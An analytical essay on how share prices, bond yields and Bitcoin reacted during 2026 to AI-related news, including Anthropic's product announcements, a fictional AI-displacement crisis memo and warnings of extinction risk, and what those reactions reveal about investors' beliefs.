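A rough calculation shows how much reassurance a calm market can offer. Markets were calm a month before prices collapsed in 1914 and 2020 but had been worried for years before 1939, so suppose they are calm before two-thirds of real disasters. Suppose they are also calm 90% of the time when no disaster is coming. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate of disaster and then sees a calm market should lower it to

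**(0.10 × 0.67)/(0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 7.6%**

Calm markets are therefore weak evidence of safety. The two-thirds figure is a guess based on three cases, and a trader who had heard AI researchers give the same warning for ten years might reasonably choose a different number.

Calm markets may not offer even this small reassurance about extinction. If traders can't profit from predicting it, they may be calm 90% of the time whether or not it is coming, and their calm should then leave the estimate at 10%. No historical case can test this, because people survived every catastrophe that economists have studied.

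## Which fears about AI have moved share prices

Investors have panicked about AI several times since the start of 2025, though seldom about the dangers its developers warn of most. In January 2025 they feared that DeepSeek's cheap model would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. A year later they began to fear that AI was capable enough to take customers away from software companies.

Clark Center Forum's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026) quotes The Economist's calculation that software shares had fallen by a third from their 2025 peak, while the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025. Other shares must have risen to offset the fall, so investors were moving money between stocks rather than preparing for an economic collapse.

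Investors had once treated the same technology as good news for companies with many office workers. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found that after ChatGPT's release, the companies whose staff did the most AI-exposed work returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than the least exposed, apparently because investors expected the more exposed companies to save on wages. By 2026 many investors had realised that customers and rivals could make the same savings, which would leave software companies with fewer users to charge and more competitors.

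### The day IBM lost 13%

On 23 February 2026, IBM's shares fell by 13.2%, their largest one-day fall since October 2000. Anthropic had published a blog post saying that its Claude Code tool could help customers modernise COBOL systems in quarters instead of years (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). COBOL is an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. A customer that can rewrite its old programs cheaply needs fewer consultants and may eventually stop buying mainframes.

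The reaction looks large for the news. IBM had sold its own AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023, and a bank that rewrites its payment system still has to test every part of it. But IBM's shareholders were already nervous. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, puts the loss for February at 27%, so the shares had fallen about 16% before that Monday.

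A fictional memo from 2028 about an economic crisis caused by AI also frightened investors that day. A small firm called Citrini Research had published it on Sunday, and Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, recommended it to his followers, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). The memo never mentions IBM, so the blog post is the better explanation for IBM's exceptional fall. Nobody can separate the two causes' effects on software shares in general.

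### From layoffs to mortgages

The memo "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" describes how displacement could become a survivable disaster. Citrini Research presents the memo's main part, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), as a scenario rather than a prediction.

In the memo's scenario, the trouble starts in software. Coding agents let a competent developer copy a mid-sized product in weeks, so customers win large discounts by threatening to build their own. Software companies also charge by the user, so a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies then lay off their own workers and spend part of the savings on AI. For example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%. Because replacing workers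 with AI saves money, a weak economy doesn't slow AI spending.

Households then spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and new drivers like her push down other drivers' pay. According to the memo, white-collar workers account for half of American employment but about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. AI agents that shop on their owners' behalf avoid the fees of delivery apps, estate agents and card companies. Companies with falling sales replace more workers with AI, and the cycle repeats. By the second quarter of 2027, America is in recession.

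Lenders suffer next. Private-credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks or public bond markets, have financed many takeovers of software firms, assuming that subscribers would keep renewing. In the memo, the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of its $5 billion loan, which then trades at 58 cents on the dollar. Life insurers own a good deal of this debt. In the memo's scenario, regulators require them to hold more capital against it just when capital is hard to raise, and markets crash in November 2027.

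In the last step of the memo's scenario, some of the borrowers behind America's $13 trillion of mortgages have lost the incomes their loans depended on, though they had excellent credit when they borrowed. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. If mortgage defaults spread, the memo's forecast is a fall of nearly 57%, as in the 2008 financial crisis.

In the scenario, the ten-year government bond yield also falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months, starting in late 2026, as investors anticipate the drop in spending. This fall fits the theory of survivable disasters, but it hasn't begun. The ten-year yield after inflation was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, so the ordinary yield must have been well above the memo's figures.

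### Citadel Securities' reply

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, answered within days in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was roughly stable.

Flight expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from it. He also thinks the price of computing power would limit how many workers AI displaces. If companies replaced workers on a large scale, their demand for computing power would raise its price until, for some tasks, a machine cost more than a person. This is the strongest part of his reply, because the memo assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper no matter how many companies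 want it.

His argument from national accounts is weaker. He argues that output can't rise while total spending falls, because everything an economy produces counts as somebody's spending. But suppose an economy produces 100 and AI raises what it could produce to 110. If displaced workers cut their spending by 10 and the owners of AI raise theirs by only 6, companies can sell only 96, so they produce 96, and the economy is in recession even though the accounts balance. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack* (2026) similarly argues that the books can balance while households lose their income to the owners of capital.

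Flight accepts that a slump is possible if wages fall and neither investment, government support nor exports make up for it. He thinks it would require near-total replacement of workers, a passive government and almost unlimited computing power. In the memo, politicians argue for too long, so the dispute is largely about speed. The University of Chicago economist Anil Kashyap told the Clark Center Forum that big organisations could not possibly change as fast as they do in the memo.

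The Forum also asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

RCM Alternatives puts the fall in the S&P 500 as a whole that week at only about 1%, which is not unusual. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that it may have been the first dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Investors soon had war in the Middle East to worry about too. By 30 April Flight saw early signs that they were becoming less concerned about displacement and more concerned about shortages of computing power and electricity (Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*).

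### Security companies change from victims to beneficiaries

Investors sold the shares of cybersecurity companies three times on news about Anthropic before they decided that the news was good for those companies.

On Friday 20 February Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches programs for flaws. Shares in cybersecurity companies began to fall within minutes, too soon for anyone to have tested the tool. Over four trading days CrowdStrike lost nearly 17%, Okta 13% and Zscaler 11%, according to Webull. IBM's fall and the Citrini memo came during those four days and probably made the losses worse.

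On 27 March a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell by about 6%, and a fund of security shares fell by 4.5% (Nath, 2026, *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6%*). *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported that day that the investment bank Stephens disagreed with the sellers. Stephens thought such a model might increase the threat from hackers instead of reducing the need for protection.

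In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in their software. CrowdStrike fell another 5% on 9 April, according to *CrowdStrike slides as AI-driven cybersecurity fears spark renewed sector selloff* (2026). Investors then came to share the Stephens view. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both early partners in Glasswing, each gained more than 70% between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*.

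CrowdStrike's shares fell by 7% on 4 June only because its forecasts disappointed investors who had bid the shares up by about 90% since March. Shah, S and Singh (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* that the shares were trading at 138 times the next year's expected earnings.

Anyone who looked only at share prices in the first few days after each announcement would have concluded that dangerous AI was bad for security companies. The first reaction to news about AI may be a poor guide to its effect on profits, because investors react before they have worked out who will pay whom.

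Banks faced a more direct threat, since hackers would like to use a model such as Mythos against them. On 7 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank executives to an urgent meeting about the danger (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026)). Bank shares are a poor test of how seriously investors took the danger, because the meeting was private and the news came out later that week, so investors had no single moment at which to react. The warning also applied to the whole industry, which gave them little reason to sell one bank and buy another.

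### Overpriced shares and borrowed money

By the summer, investors were worrying about more familiar problems. Shares in several large memory-chip companies fell by 30% in July, which forced Leopold Aschenbrenner's heavily indebted fund to sell most of its listed shares. Forced sales can push prices down even if nobody has changed their mind about the companies, so investors had lost less confidence than the July fall suggests.

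Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (25 September 2026) describes worries about excessive valuations, a market that depends on a few companies, and circular financing, in which a chip company might invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chip company's products. The chip company reports higher sales that it funded itself.

The Forum is more concerned about the wider economy than about shareholders. It cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. If companies cut this spending to half its 2026 level, the direct loss would be at most 0.9% of output, and less if they import some of the chips. A deep recession would also require lenders to fail or shareholders to cut their own spending sharply.

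These worries lasted longer than the fear of displacement, and AI shares fell sharply again in October.

### What investors made of the extinction warnings

In the second week of September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts and investors whether they cared. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No" and added that the question doesn't usually come up in his meetings.

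Some thought the warnings would help AI companies. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Shares in security companies had just risen on similar reasoning. The argument works better for hacking than for extinction, because a company can buy protection against hackers from CrowdStrike and stay in business, but no customer can avoid extinction by buying a better product.

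Others saw ordinary financial risks in the warnings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, Siebert's chief investment officer, worried more about a failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. That update cost CrowdStrike about a third of its market value in under three weeks, but the shares later recovered.

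Peck's evidence comes from interviews, and what people tell a journalist may not match how they invest. But the warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus didn't put off buyers of its shares two months later.

### Bitcoin and the broken codes

On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. Bitcoin fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 the next day, then recovered to above $54,000 by late morning, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

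The recovery didn't last, and bitcoin fell to a low of about $41,400, according to Ifeng's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site CoinDesk. On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin then rose to $44,600, about 25% down on the week. Most of the fall therefore came before the announcement, which seems to have reassured people.

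Each Bitcoin owner controls their coins with a secret number called a private key, which has a matching public key. Owners had a clear reason to worry, because a thief could take their coins if a computer could work out the private key from the public one. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, are in wallets whose public keys are already visible. A bank can order its staff to install stronger cryptography, but nobody is in charge of Bitcoin, so its users have to agree on a change. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, described Bitcoin's price as a prediction market on whether they would make the change in time (Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*).

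A 25% fall is still more than the loss of a tenth of the coins would explain, unless investors expected thieves to sell them all at once or feared that the other coins were at risk too. Borrowing made the fall worse. In one 24-hour period, exchanges and lenders forcibly closed more than $4.48 billion of cryptocurrency bets, mostly on rising prices. The investor Martin Shkreli had also spread a claim that OpenAI could make ordinary computers solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Two OpenAI researchers denied it.

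Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) lists two other causes from CoinDesk's coverage: coins moving from very old wallets and talk of higher interest rates. But James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed a significant part of Thursday's selling to fears about cryptography (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026)).

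Cybersecurity shares surged on the same news, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026). Investors had previously taken two months to see that frightened customers buy more protection, but this time they reacted sooner.

Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, puts the loss across cryptocurrencies at $200 billion. The title's comparison with false alarms fits Bitcoin, since there is no public evidence that anyone has broken its cryptography, but not the discoveries themselves, which both companies confirmed.

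### Can investors see who loses?

| News in 2026 | Price move | What happened next | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February: Anthropic's code-scanning tool | CrowdStrike −17% in four trading days | Large gains in April and May | IBM's fall and the Citrini memo |
| 22 February: Citrini memo | S&P 500 about −1% that week | Displacement fears began to ease by late April | Anthropic's new tools; later, war in the Middle East |
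| 23 February: COBOL post | IBM −13% in a day | IBM −27% over the month | Citrini memo |
| 27 March: Mythos leak | Security fund −4.5% in a day | Large gains in April and May | Earlier fears about code scanning |
| July: worries about AI valuations | Several memory shares −30% | More falls in AI shares in October | Forced sales by an indebted fund |
| September: extinction warnings | Investors reported little concern | Anthropic's shares sold well in November | Growing worries about AI companies' debt |
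| 2–5 December: weaknesses in cryptography | Bitcoin −25% in a week | An 8% rebound from the low | Forced sales, rumours and talk of higher interest rates |

The largest falls hit assets whose owners could see how they would lose money. These falls were too large to reflect only losses in the near future. The share in the earlier example, which is worth 100 and pays 4 next year, would lose only 11% of its value if it paid nothing for three years and then paid as expected. IBM's shares fell 13% in a day, and nobody thought Anthropic's blog post would wipe out three years of IBM's profits. Investors must have lowered their estimates of what IBM would earn much later. A cut in expected long-run growth from 3% to 2.4% would be enough to cause a fall of that size.

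Bitcoin pays its owners nothing, and the danger to it may be years away. CrowdStrike's price in June also depended almost entirely on distant profits. Investors are evidently willing to price remote, speculative events when they can tell which asset would lose value.

The episodes in the table are a biased sample, however. Most became well known because prices moved and journalists then looked for a reason. Anthropic publishes many blog posts, but IBM's shares hardly change on most days. A fair test would start with a list of frightening announcements compiled without looking at share prices.

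Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, also starts from prices but uses a more systematic method. She measures how much the shares of major American AI companies swing together, then separates the events that move only this industry from those that move every sector at once. The AI-specific shocks coincide with acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulation.

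That list fits the episodes of 2026, several of which began with product announcements. But it can't show that investors ignore catastrophe, because a warning that made people fear for the whole economy would move share prices in every sector, and Campos-Martins's method would not count it as an AI shock. Her method also measures the size of price swings, not their direction, so a shock may be good or bad news for the companies.

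### Old news, disbelief or nothing to sell

Investors may have reacted little to the September warnings because they had heard them before. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prices should respond only to new information, and the September warnings mainly showed that more insiders agreed.

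Investors may also have thought the warnings were wrong, and those who took them for advertising had no reason to sell. The Clark Center Forum notes that cynics could see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology just before selling shares.

The Citrini memo seems to have led some investors to sell, even though it contained no secret information and people had worried for years that AI would take office jobs. This is some evidence against the idea that investors ignore old news. Perhaps a vivid story can move prices even when its facts are familiar. But the evidence is slight, because the S&P 500 fell by only about 1% and Anthropic's announcements came at the same time.

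The memo also gave readers specific shares to sell. It named ServiceNow, DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express as losers, and Nvidia as a company that would keep reporting record sales. A warning of extinction gives investors no reason to sell one share rather than another, because extinction would threaten every asset equally.

Investors who believed the warning would have had a reason only to pay less for everything. If the average investor had gone from expecting no danger to expecting a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, share prices would have fallen by about 8%, as in the earlier example, and Peck probably would not have found analysts so relaxed. If only the owners of a tenth of all wealth had changed their minds that much, prices would have fallen by about 0.8%, and the S&P 500 often moves that much in a day for no clear reason.
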